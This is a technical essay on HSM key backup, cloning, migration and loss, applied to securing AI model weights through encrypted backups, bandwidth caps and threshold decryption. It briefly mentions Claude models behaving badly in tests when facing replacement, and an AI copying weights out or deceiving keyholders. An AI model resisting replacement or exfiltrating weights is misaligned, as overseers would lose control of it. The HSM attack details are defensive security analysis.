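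In the design proposed by Dax and colleagues, each key has a level and can wrap only keys at lower levels. The wrapped file includes the key's level and a unique identifier, and the receiving device rejects an import that does not match them. The security officer still has to load the first shared key in a safe environment, onto devices from vendors the owner trusts. The standard has since moved in this direction, and OASIS's *pkcs11 spec v3.2* includes commands for authenticated wrapping.

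Yubico's redesigned product, the YubiHSM 2, authenticates a key's permissions when it wraps the key. Biehl and Künnemann (2024) produced the first formal model of the device in *Adaptive Exploit Generation against Security APIs*. They found that an intruder cannot use the device's own encryption and decryption commands to open wrapped files. All their attacks relied on a wrap key whose value the intruder knew and which was either already in the device or could be imported with the intruder's permissions. They built each of their seven test configurations to contain a vulnerable key, so the results do not measure how often owners make such mistakes.

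An intruder who knows a wrap key can decrypt stolen backups and also forge wrapped files. In one configuration, the wrap key could import keys but not export them. The intruder could still forge a file containing a new key with broader permissions, and the device would accept it because authentication proves only that whoever made the file had the wrap key. Yubico's own backup example stores the wrap key in a plaintext file on the host computer.

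Import commands can also leak information through how they handle faulty files. In a padding oracle attack, the intruder submits many altered ciphertexts and learns a little from whether the device accepts the format of each one. *Efficient Padding Oracle Attacks* (CRYPTO 2012) describes attacks of this kind that use only decryption queries, usually through the command for importing encrypted keys. Authenticated wrapping should prevent them if the device rejects every altered file in the same way.

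### Stolen backups and domain secrets

Luna cloning avoids the wrap-and-decrypt problem because it gives the owner no export file that an intruder could submit for decryption. But the protocol is proprietary, so outsiders can check it less easily than a public standard. Focardi and Luccio object to proprietary key-management interfaces in general for this reason, and write that many turned out to be vulnerable once they were reverse-engineered or leaked.

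Cloning also does not stop a thief who has everything an approved device needs. Suppose a burglar steals the software company's backup HSM, domain secret and crypto officer's credential, which the company kept in the same office. The burglar can add another Luna HSM to the domain and clone the signing key onto it. The key still exists only in Luna HSMs, as Thales claims, and the burglar cannot see it in plaintext or export it. But the burglar can use it to sign malicious updates for as long as customers' machines accept the key.

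The company should therefore store the domain secret and the credential away from the backup. With password login, the secret can easily end up elsewhere too. In a sample backup procedure from the hosting company VNET, the administrator initializes a Luna backup HSM with a command that includes the security officer's password and the domain secret in plain text. If the administrator saved that command in a script, anyone who could read the script would have both. Red iKeys avoid this, but a company might still keep them in the same safe as the backup HSM.

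A theft from the security company RSA had similar consequences, although it did not involve an HSM backup. RSA's SecurID tokens generate login codes from secret values, and RSA kept copies of these values on a server. As Künnemann and Steel recount, attackers stole the copies and used them to fake logins at organizations such as Lockheed Martin, without needing to break into customers' tokens. RSA later began protecting the values with an HSM.

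### Quorums that collude or act under duress

Clulow noted that PKCS #11 did not specify a quorum, even though a single security officer could reset a user's password or create a new user, and then access the keys. Requiring two officers to act together would stop one malicious officer but not a conspiracy.

A quorum of cardholders that can restore a key can also steal it. The HSM checks their cards and passwords, but it cannot detect whether someone has threatened them or lied to them about which device they are approving. On Luna and nShield HSMs, one such approval has lasting effects because it covers the device rather than individual keys. A larger quorum makes collusion harder but increases the risk that lost cards will prevent recovery.

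A quorum of several cards or keys may also be controlled by fewer people than the number of cards or keys suggests. For example, one Azure administrator could generate every key pair in a new quorum. Focardi and Luccio accept that one person might hold both the security officer's account and a key manager's account. That person could break their rules alone, although the rules would still protect against an intruder in an ordinary application.

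Owners can make collusion harder to arrange by choosing cardholders from different parts of the organization, and easier to notice by sending alerts to people outside the quorum. However, an alert that arrives after the key has been copied cannot undo the copying.

### Design errors and misuse by authorized people

Several recent HSM flaws had little to do with copying. At a 2019 conference, researchers showed how to extract keys from a Gemalto HSM by combining several security problems. Entrust (2019), a competitor, wrote that its own HSMs were not vulnerable, partly because they load only software with a valid signature. In 2025, penetration testers reported an attack on Entrust's nShield Connect XC network appliances. The testers' demonstration focused on a USB port on the front of the appliance, according to Entrust's *Understanding the nShield Connect Appliance Security Advisory, published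 August 28, 2025* (2025).

According to vuln.today's *CVE 2025 59701* (2025), a vulnerability published that December lets an attacker with physical access and elevated privileges read and change the disk contents of several nShield appliances, because the contents are unencrypted. Reading the disk would not by itself reveal the keys in a Security World's key files, since the HSM encrypts those separately. Changing the disk's contents may be more serious.

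Errors during setup can make later misuse look legitimate. In January 2026, the security company Trail of Bits reviewed the scripts that the Calyx Institute, a privacy nonprofit, uses to set up its HSMs. Its report, *Calyx Institute HSM Provisioning Ceremony Scripts* (2026), lists as a medium-severity problem that the checks after a factory reset were not enough to rule out a rogue administrator key. Anyone who had planted such a key could later log in to the HSM as an administrator.

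Most published cases involve design errors, but this does not mean that design errors cause more thefts than insiders do. Researchers can buy a device, test it and publish what they find. A company whose staff copied a key may not know about it, and has good reasons to keep quiet if it does.

The design errors in copying functions mostly let someone who was allowed to use a key also copy it. Better interfaces can prevent this, as researchers have proved for several configurations. But those proofs assume that administrators are honest and that the secrets protecting the copies are safe. They don't cover a thief who has a backup and its domain secret, or a dishonest quorum, because both can use the copying function as its designers intended.

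## What happens when a key cannot be backed up or moved?

An owner can avoid the risks of copying a key, such as theft of the backup, by never copying it, as Luna's No Backup mode allows. But when the hardware fails or its manufacturer discontinues it, the owner has to create a new key and get everyone who relied on the old one to accept the replacement. Key owners have done this several times, although one replacement took more than three years. Replacing model weights would be much harder than replacing a key.

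### When the hardware reaches end of life

Amazon's first HSM service, CloudHSM Classic, ran on Luna 5 HSMs. When those devices neared the end of their supported life, Amazon decided to close the service, and customers had to move to its newer CloudHSM.

AWS published a procedure for moving symmetric keys to a new HSM if their owners had made them extractable. The new HSM generates an RSA key pair. The customer imports the public key into the old HSM, gives that key permission to wrap other keys, and uses it to wrap the symmetric key. Only the new HSM can unwrap the result. Customers who did this kept the same key, so they could still read everything they had encrypted with it.

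In 2003, Clulow had criticized wrapping keys under a caller's own public key. The instructions include no step in which the old HSM checks that the matching private key is inside another HSM. A thief with the partition's password could therefore probably have followed the same steps with their own key pair and taken the keys of any customer who could rescue them this way.

Customers could not move asymmetric keys or non-exportable symmetric keys. AWS told them to generate new keys on the new service, decrypt their data with the old keys and re-encrypt it with the new ones. For a large archive, this means reading and rewriting everything before the old service closes. Signing keys have no data to re-encrypt, but other people's machines hold the matching public key, so the software company in the earlier examples would have to send its customers a new one, most easily in an update signed with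 the old private key. In either case, the old key has to keep working until the change is complete.

The internet's domain name system (DNS), which translates names such as example.org into network addresses, went through a much larger key replacement. An extension called DNSSEC adds signatures so that resolvers, the servers that look up names for users, can detect forged answers. The signatures form a chain that starts with one key pair, the root zone's key signing key (KSK). Resolvers store the public half of the KSK and trust data whose signatures trace back to it. The Internet Assigned Numbers Authority (IANA), which the nonprofit ICANN runs, keeps the private half in HSMs at two sites.

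For years, IANA kept the DNS root zone's key-signing key (KSK) in Keyper HSMs. IANA's *Root Zone KSK HSM Update* (April 2023) announced that the manufacturer was leaving the business and had no successor product. The Keyper had no function for moving a private key to another vendor's device.

IANA did have backups. According to ICANN's *2024 Hardware Security Module Replacement* (2024), one set of smart cards held an encrypted copy of the keys and another held the key to decrypt it. In an earlier HSM replacement, ICANN stayed with the same vendor, whose newer model could import the existing KSK. The KSK could therefore be recovered after the loss of a device or a whole site, but only as long as the vendor's product line continued. This was an approved-devices claim, and the manufacturer's business decisions determined how long approved devices would be available.

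ICANN considered staying with the Keyper and had bought enough spare units to continue for many years, but it did not think it prudent to depend on unsupported hardware. It chose the Thales Luna USB HSM 7 instead and generated a new KSK on it. This made KSK-2023 redundant. IANA had generated that key on a Keyper only two weeks after announcing the manufacturer's decision, because having no successor key would have limited its options. According to its *Update on Hardware Security Modules and Rollover Plans*, IANA kept the key in reserve while it looked for new hardware. It later abandoned the key without using it to sign the root zone.

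The dates below come from IANA's *Trust Anchors and Rollovers* and IANA's *Root KSK Ceremonies*.

| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| 26 April 2024 | IANA generates KSK-2024 on a Luna HSM |
| 17 July 2024 | IANA imports it at the second site |
| 11 January 2025 | The public half appears in the root zone |
| 10 February 2025 | Resolvers that update automatically begin to trust it |
| 11 October 2026 | KSK-2024 replaces KSK-2017 as the signing key |
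| 11 January 2027 (planned) | IANA revokes KSK-2017 |
| 22 March 2027 (planned) | IANA removes KSK-2017 from the root zone |
| 29 April 2027 (planned) | IANA begins deleting KSK-2017 from its HSMs |

Generating the key took one ceremony, and most of the remaining time went into getting resolvers to trust it. A resolver that updates automatically must see the new key in the root zone, signed with the current key, for 30 days before trusting it. Others depend on software updates or an administrator. According to *The 2024-2026 Root Zone KSK Rollover* (Wessels and Arends, 2026), more than 95% of the resolvers that report which keys they hold had the new one after about 500 days. Any resolver that checked signatures but lacked the new key on 11 October would stop resolving names. The same concern led the operators to postpone the first such rollover by a year, to October 2018, after confusing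 reports about which resolvers were ready.

ICANN announced on 15 October that it had completed the 2026 rollover as planned and was assessing reports that some systems had been affected, according to *ICANNが新KSKへの切り替え完了と、今後の予定を発表* (2026), a notice from the Japanese domain registry JPRS. The rollover came three and a half years after IANA learned that it would need new hardware.

The root zone has a second key, the zone signing key, which Verisign uses to sign the zone's contents every day. Verisign also used Keyper HSMs. In June 2025, Wessels announced in *Root Zone DNSSEC Operational Update* (2025) that Verisign would start signing with a Thales HSM on 1 July and expected users to notice nothing. This key is much easier to replace because resolvers do not store it as a starting point for trust. They accept each new one because the KSK has signed it, and each is used for only three months.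 How hard a key is to replace therefore depends largely on how many other parties have to change something.

ICANN has accepted that the new KSK may also be tied to its hardware. IANA can clone the key to Luna backup HSMs, but if a better product appears, ICANN expects to introduce that product with a new key again. IANA now aims to replace the KSK every three years anyway, and to publish each successor about two years before it is needed, so a future change of supplier could coincide with a replacement that resolvers are already preparing for.

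### When the hardware erases the key

When an HSM fails suddenly, its owner has no time for an orderly handover. In July 2009, D-TRUST, which ran the certificate authority for Germany's planned electronic health card, had to create a new root certificate. According to Secorvo (2009), a German security consultancy, a power supply problem had set off the HSM's defence against attacks, which deleted all its keys. Gematik, the company responsible for the card, said the security mechanisms for root certificates had worked.

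D-TRUST evidently had no usable backup, or it could have restored the old key. Gutmann (2009) pointed out in *HSM outage causes root CA key loss* that the authority could no longer sign new certificates or revoke existing ones. The damage was small because the project was still in testing. In a reply to Gutmann, Kelm (2009) wrote that the operators kept stressing that the loss affected only "a few hundred test cards". Cards that recognized only the old root would probably have needed replacing or updating to work with the new one. After a national launch, the same fault could have required this for millions of patients' cards.

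The automatic method DNS resolvers use to accept a new key would not have helped here, because it needs the old key to sign the new one. If IANA lost every copy of the KSK before a successor was in place, resolvers would have to get the new public key through software updates or from their administrators. IANA's long standby period reduces this risk, since most resolvers trust the successor well before they need it.

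ICANN also considered accidental erasure when it chose its new HSMs. It wanted devices that could keep their keys during long periods in storage without external power. The Luna was undergoing certification at Level 3 of the current US standard, whereas the Keyper had Level 4 under the previous version. ICANN saw active tamper monitoring as the main addition at Level 4. This monitoring erases the keys when someone tries to open an HSM, even if the HSM is switched off. It needs constant power, and ICANN noted that long-life batteries can be a single point of failure.

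Apple made the opposite choice for the HSMs that protect iCloud Keychain, its password storage service. Users can leave an encrypted escrow record with Apple to recover their passwords on a new device. To retrieve the record, they must enter a security code, which may be short enough to guess. According to Apple's *Escrow security for iCloud Keychain*, a cluster of HSMs therefore allows only ten attempts. Each HSM checks the count independently, and the cluster releases the record only if a majority agree. After the tenth failure, the cluster destroys the record.

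Anyone who could rewrite the HSMs' firmware could remove that limit and try every code. To prevent this, Apple destroyed the administrator cards that permitted firmware changes. CircleID's *Does Apple Cloud Key Vault Answer the Key Escrow Question* (2016) reported that Apple put the cards through a blender. The cluster deletes its private key if anyone tries to alter the firmware or reach the key.

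Destroying the cards protected users from Apple as well as from outsiders, because no employee can misuse the cards, no burglar can steal them and no court can order Apple to hand them over. A CircleID article warned that it would not be a simple solution for Apple to keep one copy in the safe of its chief executive, Tim Cook, and give another to James Comey, then director of the FBI. Copies would have let their holders, or anyone who robbed or coerced them, change the rules for every record in the cluster.

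In exchange, Apple gave up the ability to repair the firmware. If researchers found a flaw in it, Apple would presumably have to build a new cluster and ask users to enroll again. If a cluster deletes its key by mistake, Apple tells the affected users that their escrow records are lost and invites them to re-enroll. This is a minor inconvenience for most of them, because their passwords are still on their phones and laptops. But a user who had just lost their only device would have nothing left to enroll, and the service exists partly for such people.

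A developer could apply Apple's approach to a secure weight module by destroying any credentials that allow changes to its firmware. But this would make it impossible to patch the module, and Gekker and colleagues want developers to be able to do so securely. Apple can also recover from losing a cluster's key because copies of the passwords exist elsewhere, which would not be true of weights that existed only in the modules.

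### Why weights are harder to replace

An HSM can generate a new key in seconds, and the new key is as good as the old one because both are random. The only real work is distributing the new public key or re-encrypting the data. Model weights get their value from training, so replacing them with new random numbers means training the model again.

Model weights are like the customers' data in the CloudHSM Classic case. A developer can likewise replace a model's data key by decrypting the weights on an approved machine and encrypting them again under a new key. This works only while some machine can still read the weights, because the new key cannot decrypt files encrypted under the old one.

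Even a planned replacement of a secure weight module is difficult, because its owner cannot take the weights out to encrypt them for new hardware. If the manufacturer left the business, as the Keyper's did, the developer could only keep the old modules running or train a new model, unless the designers had included a permitted way to move the weights to another module.

Based on the figures RAND cited, retraining the model would cost many orders of magnitude more than generating a key and take far longer. It would also occupy a large cluster that the developer could otherwise use to train the model's successor.

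The result would also be a different model. Training usually starts from random weights and presents the data in a random order. A developer who had recorded these choices could repeat them, but small rounding differences between runs on thousands of chips can still lead to different weights. Later stages of training add more variation, especially when the model learns from its own outputs. The new model might score similarly on most tests but respond differently to particular requests. The developer would have to repeat the safety evaluations, and customers would have to retest their products. A resolver that accepts a new KSK, by contrast, gives its users the same answers as before.

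Developers can avoid most of this expense by saving checkpoints, which are copies of the weights from partway through training, and resuming from a late one. But a late checkpoint may be nearly as useful to a thief as the finished model. Keeping one amounts to keeping a backup, and it needs the same protection as the finished model.

### How the cost of losing a model falls with time

The training cost overstates the loss if the model is already old. Competition among developers can make a leading model obsolete within months, after which its owner may have little reason to train it again. Suppose V(t) is the value that the owner still expects to get from a model of age t, and R is the cost of retraining it. If retraining were instant and restored the full value, the loss would be whichever is smaller:

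L(t) = min(V(t), R)

As an invented example, suppose a model costs $200 million to train, has $800 million of value ahead of it at release, and loses half its remaining value every four months. A developer that lost the model on the first day would retrain it. After eight months, the remaining value would equal the training cost. After a year, the remaining value would be $100 million, and the developer would do better to write the model off. Because retraining takes months, an early loss would cost the developer more than $200 million, and retraining would stop being worthwhile before the eighth month.

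This makes the option that ICANN rejected more attractive for weights. IANA hoped that spare units and new batteries would keep its Keypers in use for at least five years. That was uncomfortably short for a key that must always have a successor, but a commercial model may need to last only a year or two. A developer could initially load the weights onto more modules than it needs, then permanently disable the loading function. Module failures would reduce its capacity without ending the service, and nobody could add a new module later. A fault could still affect many modules at once. If a power problem set off attack detection in all of them, as it did in D-TRUST's HSM, the developer could lose every module.

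Accidentally losing a model's weights harms the developer most when the model is new, which is probably also when a thief has the most to gain. Some old models remain important too, because customers may have built products around a particular version, or investigators may need to rerun it to find out why it caused harm. A developer that has promised to preserve its old models cannot accept losing them.

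## Can weights be backed up without giving anyone a usable copy?

An HSM can generate a key internally, so that no copy has ever existed anywhere else. Weights can't be created this way, because training runs on a large cluster of accelerators that save checkpoints to storage. The developer loads the finished weights into protected hardware only afterward, so a readable copy has already existed outside that hardware, however secure it is.

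### The master copy

The PKCS #11 standard makes this distinction for keys. An HSM marks a key "never extractable" only if it generated the key and has never allowed it to be exported. An imported key cannot get this mark because copies may exist outside the HSM, and the same would apply to weights, which would always count as imported.

Sealing a model inside a secure weight module therefore protects it only if the developer has also dealt with every earlier copy. RAND warns that a thief can take a less secure copy even if the developer's security is otherwise comprehensive. At the second of its five security levels, RAND accepts that a company's network may contain several untracked copies, for example because researchers moved the weights to another server to work on them. The third level confines copies to a small number of centrally managed locations. In the conference talk *Security*,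 Thiergart (2025) said that developers sometimes still kept weights on researchers' laptops, though she expected this to become less common.

For SL5, RAND suggests that a developer who cannot train a model inside HSM-like devices train it on a completely isolated network and load the weights into the devices there. No other storage device holding the weights could leave that network. The developer could then delete the master copy, so that only the HSM-like devices held the weights, or keep it on the isolated network as a backup.

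The developer has to decide this before deleting the master copy, because nobody can make a backup from a secure weight module later.

### Encrypting the weights in layers

A developer can back up the master copy in unreadable form by encrypting it in two layers. Suppose a new model's weights take up 2 terabytes.

1. A machine in the training cluster generates a random 256-bit data key.
2. The machine encrypts the weights under the data key. It also computes a hash, a short fingerprint that would change if anyone altered the file.
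3. An HSM wraps the data key under a key of its own, which stays in the HSM.
4. The machine deletes its plaintext data key. The developer stores the encrypted weights in several places, along with the wrapped data key.
5. To restore the model, the developer sends the wrapped data key to the HSM. The HSM unwraps it and passes it to a machine that decrypts the weights.

If W is the weights, k the data key and h the HSM's key, the developer stores two things:

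C = Encrypt(k, W)
w = Wrap(h, k)

A thief who copies both still needs either k itself or the use of h.

The second layer of encryption is mainly for convenience. HSMs process small items such as keys and signatures, and most would take a long time to encrypt 2 terabytes. With the second layer, the HSM handles only the 32-byte data key. The developer can also replace the HSM's key by wrapping the data key again, without re-encrypting the weights.

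*Deploying AI Systems Securely* (2024), by the NSA and partners in the US and four other countries, advises organizations to encrypt stored weights, keep the keys in an HSM and archive an encrypted copy of each release. The keys should be in a different location from the encrypted model, so that nobody can reach both in one place. The guidance is for organizations that run models developed by others, but developers have at least as much reason to follow it.

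The last step, when the HSM releases the data key, is the weakest. If the HSM returns the key in plaintext to any program with the right login, anyone who steals that login can get the key without attacking the HSM. The HSM should instead check the attestation of one approved machine, then encrypt the data key so that only that machine can decrypt it.

### What a bandwidth cap protects

The draft SL5 standard gives each Weight Enclave a hardware limit on how fast data can leave it. Thiergart and colleagues intend the limit as a last defense that still works if an attacker has bypassed the others undetected. This approach depends on the model being much larger than the outputs that have to leave the enclave. Developers can reduce those outputs by processing them inside the enclave, for example by removing a model's intermediate reasoning and sending out only its answers. The draft does not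 set a value for the limit.

At 1 megabit per second, sending out the 2-terabyte model would take about 185 days:

(2 × 10¹² bytes × 8 bits) ÷ 10⁶ bits per second = 1.6 × 10⁷ seconds

The data key would take about a quarter of a millisecond:

256 bits ÷ 10⁶ bits per second = 0.000256 seconds

The figure of 185 days is optimistic, because a thief may not need the whole file. If the model has a trillion weights of 16 bits each, keeping only 4 bits of each would reduce it to 500 gigabytes. RAND adds that many models consist of partly separate "experts", so even a quarter of the weights might provide dangerous capabilities. It recommends treating the model as at least ten times smaller than it is when setting a limit. For its fourth security level, RAND suggests, as an example, letting out no more than 5% of the model's size per year, or about 25 kilobits per second for this model.

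| What the thief sends out | Size | Time at 1 megabit per second | Time at 25 kilobits per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| All the weights, at full precision | 2 terabytes | 185 days | 20 years |
| All the weights, at 4 bits each | 500 gigabytes | 46 days | 5 years |
| A quarter of the weights, at 4 bits each | 125 gigabytes | 12 days | 15 months |
| The data key | 32 bytes | 0.3 milliseconds | 10 milliseconds |

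Some of the experts RAND interviewed thought such limits were extremely useful and compatible with ordinary work, while others thought they were ineffective and very disruptive. For weights, the table supports the first group if the limit is low enough. But no limit that leaves the enclave usable can stop a key from getting out. A malicious program could hide a 256-bit key in a single ordinary-looking output, and an employee could memorize one as a list of 24 common words.

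While all the encrypted copies are inside the enclave, a thief who gets the data key out has nothing to decrypt with it. If the developer puts a backup in ordinary cloud storage, terabytes of encrypted weights are then outside the enclave, where the cap does not apply. A thief who broke into the storage account could download them in under five hours at 1 gigabit per second, perhaps months before obtaining the key. Once the thief had the key, they could decrypt that copy and would not need the plaintext weights in the enclave, which the cap would still protect.

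If an encrypted backup is kept outside the enclave, a thief can get the weights through two easier thefts instead of one very large theft from a heavily guarded place. The thief has to take both the large encrypted file from a less guarded place and the tiny key from wherever it is stored.

### Keeping the key away from the ciphertext

One response is to keep the ciphertext inside a guarded site too, by storing the backup in a second Weight Enclave. The draft SL5 standard permits several enclaves at different facilities. A thief with the key would then have to get the ciphertext past the second enclave's cap. This is probably the best protection against theft, but it is expensive. Thiergart and colleagues require guarded buildings, shielded equipment racks and specially vetted staff at every such site, so a developer is unlikely to have many. Direct network connections between enclaves are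 not allowed, so the backup would have to travel on encrypted physical media, where neither enclave's cap applies.

RAND is stricter, allowing no more than 50 gigabytes a month out of the isolated network at SL5 by all routes combined. Any disk or other medium that leaves must hold less than a hundredth of the full weights. Moving a 2-terabyte backup out under these rules would take 40 months, by which time the model might have little commercial value. RAND makes an exception for a model sealed inside an HSM-like device. If stolen, the device would still restrict what the thief could do with the model, whereas a stolen disk gives the whole model to anyone who has its key.

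Another response is to keep the data key inside protected hardware. At its fourth security level, RAND wants a TEE to generate the key that encrypts the weights and hold the only copy. The TEE would run only audited code that cannot output the key. Thiergart and colleagues want each accelerator to keep its keys in a separate secure component that the host computer cannot access, and to decrypt data only inside the accelerator. Both measures make it much harder to steal a key from a running machine. But if only one device can decrypt a backup, the backup becomes useless when that device fails, so a second copy of the key has to exist somewhere else.

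That second key can be different from the one the running machines use. Encrypting the backup under a separate data key would take a server about half an hour at a gigabyte per second. An intruder who later extracted the running machines' key from the enclave could not use it to open the backup. This inexpensive precaution largely restores the value of the cap, but only if the backup's own key does not stay in the enclave.

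Separate keys also make it feasible to require a quorum to use the backup's key. Machines that serve a model need its data key every time they start, and calling several people together for each restart would be impractical. The developer might need the backup's key only once in several years, or never.

### A backup that anyone can add to but few can read

*Disaster Recovery*, a design from the security firm Distrust, describes a "one-way box" for an organization's secrets. Adding a secret is easy, but recovering one is deliberately slow and resource-intensive. Anyone can encrypt a backup with the public key, but only the private key can decrypt it. The organization splits the private key into shares using Shamir's Secret Sharing, so that, for example, any three of five shares can rebuild it.

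Each share is stored in a different location, encrypted under a key that exists only there. The key is on a smartcard protected by a long random password, with encrypted backups on paper and on a memory card. The password is also encrypted, and an operator holds a second smartcard that decrypts it. To use a share, a courier has to collect the material from its location, and the operator, who is a different person, has to bring the matching card. With a quorum of three, this has to happen for three locations.

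The design would suit model weights, though it was not written for them. A machine in the enclave would generate a new data key, encrypt the weights with it, encrypt the data key with the public recovery key, and delete the unencrypted data key. From then on, neither the machine nor an intruder who arrived later could read the backup, because the public key left on the machine cannot decrypt anything. An intruder already on the machine could copy the data key while it was in use, so the encryption should take place inside protected hardware.

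Distrust says the design can withstand failures such as the destruction of one location, a dishonest participant, the loss of a whole cloud provider or malware on internet-connected computers. With a quorum of three out of five, recovery still works if two operators lose their cards. But the design is only meant to withstand one of these failures at a time, and a combination could let someone steal the recovery key or leave the owner without it. Assuming that failures won't coincide is reasonable for an ordinary company but much less so for a frontier developer, because the adversary in the draft SL5 standard has years and up to $1 billion to arrange several at once.

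The organization tests the recovery key before relying on it. In the setup ceremony, the participants encrypt a random message, rebuild the private key from its shares on an offline laptop and check that it decrypts the message. They then put the shares and cards into bags, cover the seals with glitter nail polish and photograph the pattern. Anyone who opened a bag would find it hard to reproduce the pattern, so the photographs can reveal a theft, although they can't prevent it.

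A real recovery has a more serious weakness, because it rebuilds the whole private key in the laptop's memory. That key opens every backup ever encrypted to it, not just the one the organization needs. If malware or a dishonest participant copied the key during one recovery, the quorum would no longer protect any of those backups.

Threshold decryption avoids this by letting the holders decrypt one backup together without rebuilding the key. One version uses an elliptic curve, on which a computer can easily multiply a point G by a number s but cannot feasibly work out s from the result. The private key is s and the public key is P = sG. The machine making the backup chooses a random number r, stores the point R = rG with the backup and encrypts the data key using the point rP. Anyone with s can compute the same point from R:

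rP = rsG = sR

Now suppose three holders have the Shamir shares s₁, s₂ and s₃. The private key is a weighted sum of the shares, with weights λ that anyone can calculate from the list of holders taking part. Each holder's HSM multiplies R by its own share and outputs only the product. Adding the products gives the required point:

λ₁(s₁R) + λ₂(s₂R) + λ₃(s₃R) = sR

The result opens only this backup, and s never exists in one place. If the final addition happens inside the HSM or accelerator that will receive the model, the data key is not exposed to any person or ordinary computer either.

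Threshold decryption needs more specialized software. Distrust chose PGP, a long-established encryption standard, partly because many programs support it and partly because it should outlive custom tools. This matters to a developer that wants to open its backups in twenty years. Even so, rebuilding a key that opens every model is a poor choice for weights, and the developer could store the threshold software's source code and a written specification with the backups.

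A system that lets anyone add a backup also lets an intruder add a false one. Public-key encryption hides the contents of a file but does not prove who made it, so after a disaster the developer might restore a model that someone had tampered with. The enclave should therefore sign each backup, and the developer should store the hashes somewhere else, as NSA recommends. An intruder who could delete or overwrite backups could destroy the model without reading it. NSA suggests storage in which nobody can change an existing file, and Distrust calls for copies with at least three storage providers.

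### Why new keys do not recall old copies

Changing the encryption keys protects only copies of the weights that have not yet been stolen. Suppose a thief copies the encrypted weights and the wrapped data key from a cloud account in January but cannot decrypt them. In March, the developer discovers the break-in and replaces the HSM's key, but the old HSM key can still unwrap the thief's data key. The developer then re-encrypts all 2 terabytes under a new data key and deletes the old files. The old data key can still decrypt the thief's copy, which contains the same model.

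The developer's remaining option is to destroy every copy of the old keys before the thief gets one, which would leave the stolen ciphertext useless. NSA advises organizations to plan for deleting keys irretrievably. Precautions against accidental loss make this harder, because the developer has to find every copy, including those in HSM backups, on retired smartcards and on paper. If a key is split into N shares and any M of them can rebuild it, the developer has to destroy at least N − M + 1 shares so that fewer than M survive. For a three-of-five split, that means destroying three shares and any spare copies of them.

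A thief could also keep a stolen backup in case it becomes easier to decrypt. Cryptographers expect 256-bit AES, the usual cipher for the data itself, to withstand quantum computers, but a sufficiently large quantum computer could break the elliptic-curve encryption that protects the keys in Distrust's design. A developer making long-lived backups has good reason to start with ML-KEM, a quantum-resistant alternative that NIST published in 2024, because switching later would not protect copies that had already been stolen. Threshold decryption, which lets keyholders decrypt a backup without rebuilding the recovery key, is less mature for schemes like ML-KEM, so the developer might have to choose between it and protection from quantum computers.

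These risks may be acceptable for a commercial model that will be obsolete in two years, but they matter more if the developer intends to keep the model indefinitely.

### Archives that outlast their hardware

In *Commitments on model deprecation and preservation* (2025), Anthropic promised to keep the weights of all its publicly released models for at least as long as the company exists. The promise also covers models that the company uses significantly internally from that point on. Anthropic's reasons were that some users value particular models, that researchers want to compare old models with new ones, and that some Claude models had behaved badly in fictional test scenarios when they faced replacement. A more speculative reason was that models might have morally relevant preferences about being retired. Anthropic described preservation as a small and low-cost first step.

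The terms have since changed slightly. Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026) makes an exception for extreme cases, such as a legal duty to delete the weights, and adds that the company will try to find a way to preserve them even if it ceases to exist.

Anthropic's archive of model weights will keep growing. According to *Model deprecations*, the company regularly retires older models, after which requests to them fail. *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3*, however, reports that Anthropic retired that model on 5 January 2026 but kept it available to paying subscribers, and to developers on request. Anthropic has not promised this for every model, because the cost rises roughly in line with the number of models it serves. But it wants to be able to make past models available again, so it must be able to open the archive.

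Storing the ciphertext for decades is fairly easy, since the developer can copy it to new disks without decrypting it. Preserving the keys is harder, because they have to last through several generations of HSM. If each generation lasted ten years, an archive kept for forty would go through at least three migrations. Each time, the developer has to move the old keys or re-encrypt the weights while a working HSM still holds those keys, and cannot simply switch to a new key as ICANN did when it gave up the Keyper.

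Before each migration, the owner should check that the old HSM permits it and that the destination is a genuine HSM. Wrapping all the data keys under one archive key makes migration simpler, because only that key has to move, but anyone who steals it can expose every model. Separate archive keys for each model, or for each year's models, would limit the damage but require more work at every migration.

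The people holding the shares will change as well. The owner can issue new shares of the same secret without rebuilding it. If f(x) is the polynomial behind the old shares, the holders jointly create a random polynomial g(x) with g(0) = 0 and add its values to their shares:

f′(x) = f(x) + g(x)

The secret is the polynomial's value at zero, which does not change, so the public recovery key stays the same too. New shares do not combine with old ones, so a thief who stole two shares before the change and one after it would not have a quorum of three. But three old shares could still recover the secret, so former holders have to destroy theirs.

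If the company closed, someone else would need both the ciphertext and a quorum of shares. A university or national archive might be willing to take them, but it would probably have less money for security than a frontier developer. Giving some shares to outside institutions in advance could help, as long as those institutions could not form a quorum before the shares were needed.

*On model weight preservation* considers a case in which Anthropic has had to quickly shut down a model with dangerous capabilities, for example in building biological weapons. It argues that keeping the weights could be unacceptably reckless if the danger were severe enough, because an outsider might steal them or an AI might copy them out. The exception to preservation for extreme cases may cover such a model, although Anthropic's only example is a legal requirement.

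Write-only backup answers part of this objection. An AI that controlled every computer on the developer's network could copy the ciphertext but could not decrypt it without persuading or deceiving several people who keep their key shares offline. If even that risk were too high, the developer could destroy enough shares to make the archived copy permanently unreadable. It would also have to delete every plaintext copy and every other copy of the data key, including any on the cluster that trained the model.

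## How does a new machine show that it may receive the weights?

A developer can send encrypted weights to a new site by any route, but the machines there cannot run the model until they have the data key. In key release, the key service gives a machine the key once the machine's attestation satisfies the service's policy. Nobody has to take part, whereas somebody has to supply the domain secret when a Luna HSM joins a security domain. Automatic release is useful because machines that serve a model need the key again each time they restart, but it also lets anyone who can change the policy decide which machines can decrypt the weights.

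### From encrypted weights to a running model

NVIDIA has published a reference architecture for running one company's model on another company's servers. It uses a confidential virtual machine, which is one that runs inside a TEE. Suppose the developer of the 2-terabyte model wants to serve it from a partner's data center. Following NVIDIA's *Attestation and Key-Release Flow*, the process would go like this:

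1. The developer builds and signs the image that the virtual machine will start from, encrypts the weights and writes a release policy. It uploads the data key and the policy to an on-premises key management system.
2. The partner configures its servers, turns on the GPUs' confidential mode and starts the virtual machine from the developer's image.
3. A verifier sends the virtual machine a nonce, a random number that it uses only once.
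4. A program in the virtual machine collects evidence from the processor and the GPU, along with measurements of the image, all tied to the nonce.
5. The verifier compares the evidence with the policy and with reference values, which are the measurements that an approved machine should produce.
6. A key broker, the part of the key management system that hands out keys, confirms who is asking and what the verifier concluded. It then sends the data key over a secure channel.
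7. The virtual machine decrypts the weights in protected memory and starts accepting requests.

The nonce prevents an attacker from replaying a good machine's old evidence. The verifier also rejects machines with unexpected firmware, disabled security features or revoked certificates.

In simplified form, the key service releases the key to a machine x only if

root(x) ∈ R, measurement(x) ∈ M and version(x) ≥ v

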